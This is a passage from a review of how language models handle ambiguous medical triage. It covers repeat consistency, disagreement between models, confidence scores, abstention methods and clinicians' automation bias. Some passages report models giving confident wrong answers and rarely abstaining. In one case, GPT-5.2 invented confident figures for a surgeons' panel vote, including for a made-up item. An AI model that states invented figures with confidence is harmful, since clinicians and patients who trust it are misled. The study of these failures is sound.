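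McCoy and colleagues also found that the models favoured extreme ratings and often changed their assessments when new information should have made no difference. ICT&health's *Study* (2025), a trade-press report, adds that the models tried to find meaning in irrelevant facts that experienced clinicians would ignore.

Some of the gap in scores may reflect how people and models use the scale. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* found that answering 0 to every item gives an artificially high score, an advantage for people who choose 0 when unsure over models that avoid it. The line between +1 and +2 is also vague. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist exams in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, warns that even expert panels can misunderstand the five-point scale and cites a recommendation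 to use three points. A model that reads +2 as "clearly more likely" would look over-certain even if it were not.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) later applied the format to emergency medicine, using 787 items written from 194 real cases. The items reveal evidence in the order a physician might receive it. Two emergency physicians rated the items independently and gave the same score only 52.6% of the time. A third physician settled their disagreements, so the models' scores measure agreement with a single consensus answer and do not reflect the spread of the physicians' ratings.

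The models in this study differed widely in how often they gave the neutral answer, 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning made 737 ratings other than 0, while Gemini 2.5 Flash made 318 and GPT-5.2 made 354. Evidently, not all models avoid the neutral answer. These counts do not show which model is over-certain, because that depends on how often 0 was the right response.

### How often triage advice repeats

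The most recent triage figures on repeated questions come from urology. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) sent 50 written cases to six chatbots on 15 August 2026. They sent each case three times, in Chinese, each time in a new conversation with no instructions about how to answer. Two urologists then sorted the replies into three levels: emergency department now, routine outpatient appointment, or home observation.

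| Chatbot | Same level in all three runs |
|---|---|
| Ant Afu | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% |
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% |
| Kimi 3.0 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% |

The urologists agreed almost perfectly on how to sort the replies (a kappa of 0.991), so careless sorting cannot account for much of the variation. A chatbot that gave its most frequent level 98% of the time on every case would give the same level in all three replies 94% of the time, and one that did so 92% of the time would give the same level in all three 78% of the time. More probably, the chatbots gave the same level every time on most cases and varied on a few.

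These figures fit the AcuityBench result, and they come from ordinary replies that newer models gave through their web interfaces, without having to choose a letter. But they cannot show over-certainty. Half of the cases were emergencies, which the chatbots nearly always recognised, and a good triage system should give the same answer to a clear case all three times. Cai and colleagues also gave each case a single reference level, so the answers cannot be compared with a spread of physician opinion.

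Agreement between runs also tends to fall as the number of possible answers rises, so a repeat rate means little without the number of options. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026) gave three models 40 items three times each, with five options per item. GPT-5.2 gave identical answers on 70% of the items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro on 55%. Most of the differences were small, with the three answers within one point of each other on 85% to 90% of items.

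### A panel of 77 surgeons

The spine study mainly aimed to find out whether models can tell which statements experts support. A panel that began with 77 surgeons had voted on what research on endoscopic disc surgery should always report, such as particular complications or instruments. In January 2026, İyigün and colleagues asked the same three models to rate 166 of these items from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The panel had not reached consensus on 68 of them.

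The three models agreed with most items, placing between 81.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 95.8% (GPT-5.2) of their ratings in the top two categories. All three endorsed 31 items that fewer than half of the surgeons had supported, such as the speed settings of surgical devices, which 38% of the panel wanted reported. They also all endorsed every item with strong panel support except one.

Some of this was due to how the question was asked. When the models had to reply with a single digit, GPT-5.2's share of ratings in the top two categories fell by 30 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 15, while Claude's hardly changed. The new prompt also told them not to decline to answer, so the change of format may not be the only cause. In addition, a model faces no extra work if it agrees that researchers should report one more thing, whereas surgeons may think of the paperwork.

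However, the models' ratings did rise with the panel's support, with correlations between 0.565 and 0.709. The ratings therefore reflected which items surgeons consider important, but this differs from identifying the items that divide them. Surgeons were most divided on items with support near 50%, whereas most of them agreed to leave out an item with 30% support. A model could rank all 166 items correctly by support and still not show which were contested, unless it could also identify the rating on its own scale that corresponded to 50% support.

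### Disagreement between models

The contrary evidence comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 published studies and drew 100 texts from each. Thirteen models, ranging from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the texts. The three researchers, all doctoral students, also labelled them, using the same written rules and without discussing difficult texts. The models disagreed with one another more on the texts that the researchers also disagreed on.

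This is compatible with VALUEPRISM, because the two studies measured different kinds of variation. Chandak and colleagues' entropy figures describe how much one model varies when asked again. Nakamura and colleagues' finding concerns how much models differ from each other. When several models contribute equally to a pool of answers, its entropy is the sum of the two:

entropy of the pool = average entropy within each model + average divergence of each model from the pool

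Suppose that eight of thirteen models always answer D to a message and the other five always answer C. The pooled answers have an entropy of 0.96 bits, all from differences between the models, since each model's own entropy is zero. Asking any one model the same question a hundred times would show no uncertainty.

If each model has its own fixed threshold, differences between models can show that a case is borderline when repeating the question to one model does not. Suppose three models advise going to the emergency department when the risk of a clot reaches 5%, 8% and 12%, respectively. All three would send in a patient with a 40% risk. For the woman with the sore calf, whose risk is 10%, two would advise going and one would not. Each would give the same advice every time, because running a model again changes its wording but not its threshold. Physicians with steady habits and different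 thresholds would produce the same pattern.

It is uncertain whether this works in medicine. Models do differ at least somewhat in how they weigh values. In VALUEPRISM, the average distance between two models' value weightings was 0.100, compared with 0.114 between two physicians, a difference well within chance. But these figures summarise each model over all 50 cases, so they do not show whether the models disagree on the same dilemmas as the physicians. Chandak and colleagues have published the raw answers, so anyone could check this.

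Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, asked four older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, and 36 medical students yes-or-no questions about home care, clinic visits and tests. Three students read each case. The models tended to agree with one another more than the students did, both on the original cases and on versions with the patient's gender or style of writing changed, but the difference was not significant.

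The contrast was sharper when the researchers replaced the original case with a model-written summary of a simulated consultation, which may have hidden or played down some of the clinical information. The students agreed with each other less on the summaries than on the originals, while the models agreed with each other more. If a loss of information caused the students' disagreement, disagreement between these models would have been a poor warning of that loss. But Gourabathina and colleagues compared overall levels of agreement, so the pattern may not hold in individual cases. Students also may not disagree about the same things as emergency physicians.

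The three leading models that AcuityBench pooled also reached a majority on most cases where physicians disagreed widely. Nakamura and colleagues used a much more varied set of models, including several small ones. The small models' mistakes on difficult texts may have added to the pattern. Three similar models from large companies might give a weaker signal.

Nakamura and colleagues also found that clearer labelling rules increased agreement, both among people and between people and models. Unclear rules had therefore caused some of the disagreement, and the same may be true in triage. Two physicians who differ over what a clinic can do within 48 hours might agree if the definition of C specified this.

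### Reasoning, training and stated proportions

Training that rewards a model for reaching a single correct answer may be one cause of concentrated answers. Developers use this training, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to produce models that reason at length before replying. It suits mathematics, where one answer is right, but may discourage a model from treating several answers as plausible.

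Ni and colleagues tested this on their non-medical labelling tasks by comparing DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models from the same series with conventional models built on the same foundations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the first method did better than the second. "Contested" items are those on which at least a third of the human labellers disagreed with the majority.

| Comparison | Closer to the human split, all items | Closer to the human split, contested items | Better at predicting the majority label |
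|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-trained model against conventional model | 62.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| Conventional model with written reasoning against the same model without | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Five labelled examples in the prompt against none | 41.3% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Stated proportion against ten repeated answers | 92.5% | 98.3% | 28.3% |

The reasoning-trained models came closer to the human split on ordinary items, where people mostly agree, and did much worse on contested ones. Training that narrows the range of answers would have this effect, since a narrow range is correct when people agree. Written reasoning itself is probably not the cause, because asking conventional models to reason before answering improved their match with the human split. Making the reasoning-trained models think for longer did not significantly improve their match on the contested items.

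The percentages count wins but do not show how large the differences were. Most of the reasoning-trained models were "distilled" (trained to imitate the output of the full DeepSeek-R1), so the comparison cannot separate the effects of reinforcement learning and imitation.

Within medicine, the evidence about reasoning is mixed, and it is indirect because none of it concerns variation between repeated answers. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of McCoy and colleagues' study, found that o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, scored 58.5% on the script concordance items, below GPT-4o at 63.6%. PcMed Project reports that reasoning-tuned models in the final study overused strong answers. Yet o3, also a reasoning model, came first. In Mehandru and colleagues' emergency cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5's count of non-neutral ratings rose from 418 to 737 with extended reasoning,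 while GPT-5.2's fell from 354 to 323.

VALUEPRISM suggests that reasoning training is not necessary for consistent answers. Its twelve models included conventional ones such as Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, and only one had a median entropy above zero. Something other than reasoning training must therefore make the answers consistent, though reasoning training may make them more so.

Asking a model for the proportion of people who would give each answer looks more promising than changing its training. In Ni and colleagues' study, the stated proportions matched the human split more closely and, in 95% of comparisons, were better at identifying the items on which people disagreed. Repeated answers failed to identify such items in VALUEPRISM. Adding labelled examples to the prompt was less reliable. It usually helped with labelling hate speech, but on preferences between chatbot replies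 it moved the models further from the human split in every comparison.

The percentage a model states can also be a default figure. To check whether models had memorised the surgeons' votes, İyigün and colleagues asked about the published results, including the percentage of the panel that had endorsed particular items. GPT-5.2 answered seven questions with confident figures and was right once. It also repeated one of its figures for an item that the researchers had made up. Recalling a published vote differs from estimating how physicians would judge a patient, but a model could also give a default figure when asked for such an estimate.

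## Whether a model's certainty warns of its errors

Asking a model the same question several times has so far been a poor way to find the cases that divide physicians, but it might still help identify the model's errors. If a model is wrong more often when its answers vary, or when it states low confidence, a hospital could use the consistent answers and send the other cases to a clinician. This plan would miss cases where the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

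### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has an AUC of 1.

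Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is a separate property from AUC. Suppose two models each triage ten messages and get six right. The first model's confidence is 60% on every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUC is 0.5, because its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. The second model's confidence is 95% on its six right answers and 85% on its four wrong ones. Its calibration error is 0.37, mostly because every answer with 85% confidence is wrong. Yet its AUC is 1, and a hospital that reviewed every answer with confidence below 90% would catch all four errors.

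Repeated answers can be assessed the same way, using the share that match the most common answer as the score. Say a third model answers each message five times. On the six messages it gets right, its most common answer appears 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 and 3 times, and on the four it gets wrong, 5, 5, 4 and 3 times. Among the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the larger share in nine and ties in ten. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (9 + 5)/24, or 0.58. Two of the four errors are unanimous, so no threshold can separate them from the four unanimous correct answers. A model that nearly always repeats its answer produces many such ties, so over-certainty limits how well repetition can identify errors, even when the model is fairly accurate.

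### Stated confidence and repeated answers

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared these signals on 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case had up to five images, a few words about the patient and five possible answers. Four models answered every case 20 times at a temperature of 1 and gave a percentage confidence with each answer.

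Han and colleagues tested four signals: stated confidence, entropy, majority share and a weighted score. The weighted score multiplies an answer's share of the 20 runs by the average confidence the model stated for that answer. An answer that appears in 15 runs with an average confidence of 80% scores 0.75 × 80, or 60. A case's score is the highest score among its answers. The table gives each model's accuracy by majority vote, then the AUC of each signal.

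| Model | Cases right | First stated confidence | Average stated confidence | Entropy | Majority share | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3% | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.779 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.755 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.671 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.576 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

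The weighted score did best for three of the four models, and for GPT-4o it was the only signal significantly better than chance. But its lead over the plain majority share is small, and 94 cases are too few to tell which is better. For Gemini 3 Pro, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.731 to 0.920 for the weighted score and 0.682 to 0.897 for the majority share.

Variation between runs seems to be a sign of errors in Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and a weaker one in Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With GPT-5 and Claude, asking once for a percentage gave most of the benefit of asking 20 times, but with Gemini 3 Pro it was almost useless. A hospital would therefore have to test the signal on the model it uses, and probably again whenever the model changes.

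Of Claude's five signals, its first stated confidence discriminated best between right and wrong answers, as measured by AUC, but had the worst calibration error (0.340, against 0.192 for the weighted score). The comparison is slightly uneven because Han and colleagues checked the first stated confidence against the first answer and the other signals against the answer that won over all 20 runs.

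These results are compatible with VALUEPRISM, which found almost no relation between the variation in a model's answers and physicians' disagreement. A model's answers may vary when it does not recognise an abnormality on a scan, yet stay the same on a dilemma that divides experts. The quiz cases also had an official answer, which many triage messages lack.

### When information is missing

Triage messages often omit important information, and a useful confidence score should fall when they do. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Confidence Fails* with 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They ran five models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and the small Mistral 7B, at a temperature of 0 and asked each to give a confidence score with every answer.

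In one experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added increasingly strong warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence hardly changed. GPT-4o's average fell from 0.909 with no warning to 0.895 with the strongest, and GPT-5's fell from 0.809 to 0.798. The researchers interpret this as a failure to take in uncertainty. But the warnings were false. The questions had not changed and accuracy stayed about the same, so keeping the same confidence was arguably correct. Mistral's result is more damaging, because its confidence averaged over 97% at every warning level while it got about half the questions right.

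In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Choosing that option counted as abstaining, which means withholding an answer and passing the case to a person. GPT-4o abstained on 38.2% of the questions, Mistral on 23.8% and GPT-5 on only 19.2%.

On that measure GPT-5 looks worse than the older GPT-4o, but its confidence tells a different story. Its average fell to 0.691, and it gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. A hospital that reviewed every answer below 0.8 would have caught about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 31% of GPT-4o's. A model can therefore fail to abstain when offered the option and still give a usable warning. (The published figures for a fifth model, Llama 3 8B, are inconsistent, with more confident errors than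 errors.)

The experiment is an imperfect stand-in for a vague message, because only the right option was missing and all the clinical facts were still there. "None of these" would have described the problem better than insufficient information, so a model that read the new option literally had some reason to reject it.

Physicians decline to judge more often as questions get harder. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, asked ten physicians and nine models to grade written answers to medical questions, with the option to abstain if they lacked the expertise. The median physician abstained on 2.68% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.74% of those to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers overall, and two of the most accurate models never abstained.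 The other two models, both small, abstained more often, but about as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

The models' lower abstention rate may be partly justified here, because a model with broad medical knowledge may lack the relevant expertise less often than a neurologist grading questions outside neurology. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, and it agreed with the panel's consensus almost as well as an individual physician did (a kappa of 0.694 against 0.709).

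Srirag and colleagues let models either choose a triage level or wait for more of the conversation between nurse and patient. Most models chose a level after a quarter or half of the conversation. Expert clinicians given the same choice on 50 conversations tended to wait longer. The clinicians' labels agreed almost perfectly with the reference labels, while the best model reached a weighted kappa of only 0.295. Most of the models apparently gave no useful sign that they needed more information.

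### Using a second model as a check

If one model's steadiness is weak evidence, a hospital might run a second model and review only the cases on which the two disagree. Zhou and Li (2026) simulated this in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, using 300 messages to an online medical service and four labels that closely match the A to D scale. They formed five pairs of model set-ups from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and accepted a label whenever both set-ups in a pair gave it.

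The pairs of models disagreed on 32.0% to 42.7% of the messages, and those messages would go to a person. Only 53.8% to 59.9% of the accepted labels were right. The table shows detailed results for the most accurate pair, Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and the range across all five pairs.

| Label both models gave | Messages | Right | Range across the five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 72 | 66 (91.7%) | 90.7–97.9% |
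| Routine visit | 41 | 26 (63.4%) | 54.0–63.4% |
| Urgent clinician review | 59 | 14 (23.7%) | 23.7–27.0% |
| Emergency | 20 | 9 (45.0%) | 45.0–55.6% |

Two models that agree on urgent review are wrong about three times in four. Most of these errors must be over-triage. Qwen3 8B missed 11 of the 26 emergencies in the collection, so at most 11 of this pair's 45 wrong urgent labels can belong to emergencies, and at least 34 belong to patients who needed less urgent care. Most of the messages marked urgent for clinicians could wait, but up to 11 might come from people who should already be in hospital.

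Wrong self-care labels, by contrast, always understate the care needed, because no lower level exists. If the hospital accepted only self-care labels from this pair, clinicians would be spared 72 of the 300 messages, and six patients would be told they could stay at home when they needed at least an appointment. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious those six cases were. The overall accuracy of 59.9% does not help with this decision because it averages a fairly dependable signal with a very poor one.

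Part of the asymmetry arises because self-care was the correct label for 48% of the messages and urgent review for 12%, and models are more often wrong when they assign a label that is rarely correct. The prompt also told the models to choose the higher level when in doubt. The two researchers who set the reference labels, by correcting drafts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed the same rule but may have been in doubt less often. No clinician checked their labels, so the 24% to 27% is only a rough estimate.

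Even so, it is a bad sign for AcuityBench's ambiguous cases, where the pooled models tended towards C, the equivalent of urgent review. When models agree on C, the reason may be a shared bias towards it. Zhou and Li report more favourable results, with review raising performance well above that of any single model, but they also assume that the reviewer is always right about the messages on which models disagree, which are likely to be the harder ones.

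### Abstention with a statistical guarantee

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) describe a method that sets a limit in advance on the errors that remain, an assurance that choosing a threshold by trial and error does not give. In the system they used, a small model, Qwen3-8B, answers a multiple-choice medical question eight times. If the answers differ, the system looks up medical documents and tries again, for up to eight rounds, until all eight answers agree.

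Agreement at the end of this process is nearly useless for predicting errors, with an AUC of 0.512 on the MedQA exam questions, because the system is built to reach agreement. Agreement among the first eight answers predicts errors better, with an AUC of 0.677. But of the 746 questions on which the first eight answers all matched, 100 (13.4%) were answered wrongly. On a harder set of expert questions, 79.0% of the initially unanimous answers were wrong.

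Wang, Wang and Yang use two further signals to separate these answers. The first is whether the conclusions of the eight explanations support one another. For the second, the system searches for evidence against its own answer, adds the documents it finds to the prompt and asks the model eight more times.

In one question, a patient who had spent a week in hospital after a stroke developed pneumonia. All eight answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. After a search on pneumonia caught in hospital, all eight changed to the correct answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*. Contrary evidence overturned only 14.0% of the wrong unanimous answers and 4.2% of the right ones. Telling the model to reconsider without giving it any documents overturned none. The two signals together had an AUC of 0.685, which is useful, but many errors still had high scores.

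The guarantee comes from how the method chooses a threshold:

1. The hospital picks the highest error rate it will tolerate among answered questions, here 15%, and the risk it will take that the guarantee fails, here 5%.
2. It collects questions with known answers and groups them by how agreement arose: at once, after discussion, or never. The system always abstains on questions where it never reaches agreement.
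3. Within each of the other two groups, it ranks the questions by score and considers 20 possible rules: answer the top 5%, the top 10%, and so on up to all of them.
4. For each rule, it counts the errors among the questions the rule would answer. It then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 15%.
5. It accepts a rule only if that probability is below 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The division by 40 allows for testing 20 rules in two groups, any of which might pass by luck.
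6. It adopts the accepted rule that answers the most questions. If no rule passes, the system abstains on the whole group.

The test in step 5 is strict. A rule that answers 200 of the known questions and gets 20 wrong has an error rate of 10%, but it fails because a system with a true error rate of 15% would do at least this well about 2.5% of the time. To pass, the rule could get at most 15 wrong.

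With a limit of 15%, the method answered an average of 55.3% of the immediately unanimous MedQA questions and withheld answers to the rest. Of the answers it gave, 9.0% were wrong. Those answers covered about 32% of all MedQA questions, so a hospital that relied on them alone would still send about two-thirds of the questions to a clinician.

Much of that withholding reflects a shortage of data. The unanimous group's error rate was 13.4% before any filtering, so the system could have answered every question in it without exceeding the 15% limit. It abstained because it had too few questions with known answers to establish this. When Wang, Wang and Yang supplied more, the share answered rose to 89.2%. A 10% limit is below the group's unfiltered error rate, so the system has to withhold some answers to meet it. Even with the extra questions, it answered only 21.9% of the group at that limit,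 with an error rate of 6.5%.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all questions, not for each kind of question. Among the 42 unanimous questions in emergency medicine, 26.2% of the answers were wrong, and the rule reduced this only to 19.1%, above the 15% limit. The sample is small, but these are the questions closest to triage. The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the known ones, so a hospital would have to repeat the procedure when its mix of patients changed. All three models tested have about eight billion parameters, and a stronger model would have to be tested separately.

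### Training uncertainty into a model

Another approach changes the model so that its probabilities better match how often its predictions are correct. In *CURA* (Clinical Uncertainty Risk Alignment), Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict an event, such as death within seven days, from hospital discharge summaries. CURA first converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar patients get similar lists, and then trains a set of small classifiers with two added penalties.

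The patient-level penalty discourages confident mistakes. With *a* for the probability the model gave to what actually happened, and *u* for the entropy of its prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is

−(1 − *a*) ln *u* − *a* ln(1 − *u*)

If the model predicts a 2% risk of death, *u* is 0.14. The penalty is about 0.19 if the patient lives and 1.92 if the patient dies.

The other penalty links each prediction to the outcomes of similar patients. For deaths within seven days, CURA finds the 200 most similar patients in the training data and calculates the share who died, *q*. It then pulls the prediction towards *q*, with a weight *w* that is largest when the outcomes of those patients were evenly mixed. This has the same effect as training on a softened label,

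*t* = (*y* + *wq*)/(1 + *w*)

where *y* is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. Suppose a patient survived but 60 of the 200 similar patients died. At the default setting, the target moves from 0 to only about 0.003. Even so, adding this penalty alone reduced the average squared error of the predictions (the Brier score) from 0.032 to 0.023, which is more than so small a shift would lead one to expect. The patient-level penalty alone reduced it to 0.019, and both together to 0.015.

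Even with that gain, CURA's Brier score for seven-day mortality is worse than the 0.009 a model would get by giving every patient a risk of 0.88%, the share who died. The same holds for the other four events tested. The training gives extra weight to rare events, which probably inflates the predicted risks, and CURA seems to undo part of the inflation. CURA ranks patients well, with an AUC of 0.892 for seven-day mortality, but its percentages remain too high. In four of the five tasks, it also reduced false reassurance, the share of patients who had the event although the model had given them both a low risk and a low uncertainty.

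CURA defines a patient as ambiguous when similar patients had mixed outcomes, which is different from physicians disagreeing about the patient. Panel votes on similar messages could replace the recorded outcomes, but CURA uses more than 100,000 hospital stays for each task, and AcuityBench has only 667 cases with panel votes.

### Cases without a correct label

Each of these methods needs a key that marks an answer right or wrong. The panel split three to two between C and D for the woman with the sore calf, so a key based on the majority would mark C right and D wrong. A model's uncertainty between the two levels would then count as a useful warning if its top answer was D and as needless doubt if its top answer was C, even though uncertainty is appropriate for her case either way.

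Scoring against an answer key can also count a premature answer as correct. In a small check for *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, a clinician reviewed 16 cases and deferred judgement in six. In one of those six, the clinician thought that only time would show what was wrong with the patient. The model had chosen A, which matched the reference label, so every method above would have scored its answer as correct.

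Researchers could adapt the guarantee by comparing each answer with the vote of one physician drawn at random from the panel, instead of with a single key. The calculation in step 4 would work as before, since each case still produces a match or a mismatch. A limit of 15% would then mean that, averaged over the cases the model answers, no more than 15% of physicians would have chosen another level. Any answer about the woman with the sore calf would contradict at least 40% of her panel, so a good rule would pass her message to a person. The rule would need a score that identifies such cases, and VALUEPRISM suggests that variation between runs is the wrong one. A model's estimate of how physicians would vote is more promising.

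Patient outcomes can provide an answer key for some disputed cases where the physicians' votes do not. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) separates the probability that a patient needs emergency care from the relative harm of missing an emergency and raising a false alarm. Researchers can check a model's estimate that the woman has a one-in-ten chance of a clot against the scans of similar patients, and score its confidence in that estimate in the usual way. But the scans can't show whether that chance is high enough to send her to hospital tonight. A model that answers C every time has applied some trade-off between the two harms, and its consistency is no evidence that she, her physician or the hospital would accept that trade-off.

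## How clinicians and patients use triage advice from models

The woman with the sore calf may read a model's answer on her own phone, or a nurse on an advice line may see it beside her message. Three of her five physicians chose C and two chose D, so an answer of only "C" could harm patients. The nurse does not learn that a colleague might send the woman to hospital tonight. Because the answer looks settled, the nurse may not ask whether the woman is short of breath. Everyone who sends a similar message also gets C, whereas a group of physicians would have sent some of them to hospital.

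Trainee general practitioners in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, said that language models made them feel less uncertain, mainly by confirming what they already thought. One spoke of "a false sense of security". A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". These are clinicians' impressions, and neither study measured harm to patients.

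### The case for uniform advice

Differences between clinicians are often arbitrary, and a tool that removes them could be an improvement. In *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, nurses interviewed in China expected AI to reduce triage errors caused by differences in experience. Coussens and Ly found gaps between clinicians in hospital admissions but no visible difference in deaths, so it is hard to see what patients gain from such gaps.

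In a rough calculation, giving everyone the same advice also leads to fewer errors. Suppose 1,000 people send the same message, and 60% of physicians would answer C and 40% D. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that C is right for all of them and a 40% chance that D is. A model that always answers C gives wrong advice to 400 people on average, compared with 480 for physicians who split 600 to 400.

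In this example, however, the model is wrong about either none of the 1,000 patients or all of them, while the physicians are wrong about 400 or 600. Errors that affect every patient are also harder to discover. Coussens and Ly relied on differences between physicians to test whether extra admissions saved lives, and if everyone gets C, no comparable group gets D.

The benefit of uniform advice therefore depends on why the physicians disagreed. If the disagreement was noise, removing it is an improvement. If the physicians had different risk thresholds, replacing them with a single one is acceptable if somebody has chosen it deliberately and can defend it. Uniform advice helps least when a fact is missing, because a physician who asks about the woman's breathing will do better than one who always answers C or always answers D.

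### What patients do with good advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well a model's medical knowledge carries over into patients' decisions. They gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual source at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

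When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the level no better than the control group did and were worse at naming conditions.

Some of the loss happened at the start of the conversations. In 16 of the 30 that Bean and colleagues read, the first message left out important information. In seven of those, the person supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. More was lost when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were barely able to tell good suggestions from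 bad ones.

The model's apparent confidence influenced at least one participant, who explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". But the advice could depend on small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient in place of the human participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level in all ten runs or in none. Real people's choices varied much more, so tests with simulated patients can miss variation among users as well as among physicians.

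The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. It also did not test how people handle advice about ambiguous cases, because three physicians had revised every scenario until they agreed that the right level was unambiguous. People would presumably find it no easier to choose among several suggestions when experts disagree.

### Physicians and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians,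 the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians with error-free model recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. Consulting the model was voluntary, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

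Only half of the flawed group's cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average, or 28 points. The trial compared this group with one that received good advice and had no group without a model, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from missing out on help.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

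Experience seems to protect people from wrong AI advice more in some settings than in others. Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, with a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university summary of the study, reports that explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady, but they deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

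All of these experiments used advice that was definitely wrong. On an ambiguous triage case, C may be as defensible as D, so following the model is not necessarily a mistake. But the displayed answer will probably still influence nurses. Those who see a C will choose it more often than they would have on their own, and they will agree with one another more without having learned more about the patient.

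### Showing clinicians the uncertainty

One possible remedy is to show users how unsure the model is. A few experiments have varied how this uncertainty is shown, but none of those described here concerned triage.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 radiologists, oncologists and other breast-care clinicians diagnose ultrasound images, first alone, then with an AI suggestion, then with a probability for each diagnosis. Low confidence scores made clinicians trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer, which is roughly the desired response. But the clinicians saw the displays in a set order, so practice and fatigue may have affected the comparison. The system was an image classifier with 81% accuracy, and a language model's probabilities may be less informative.

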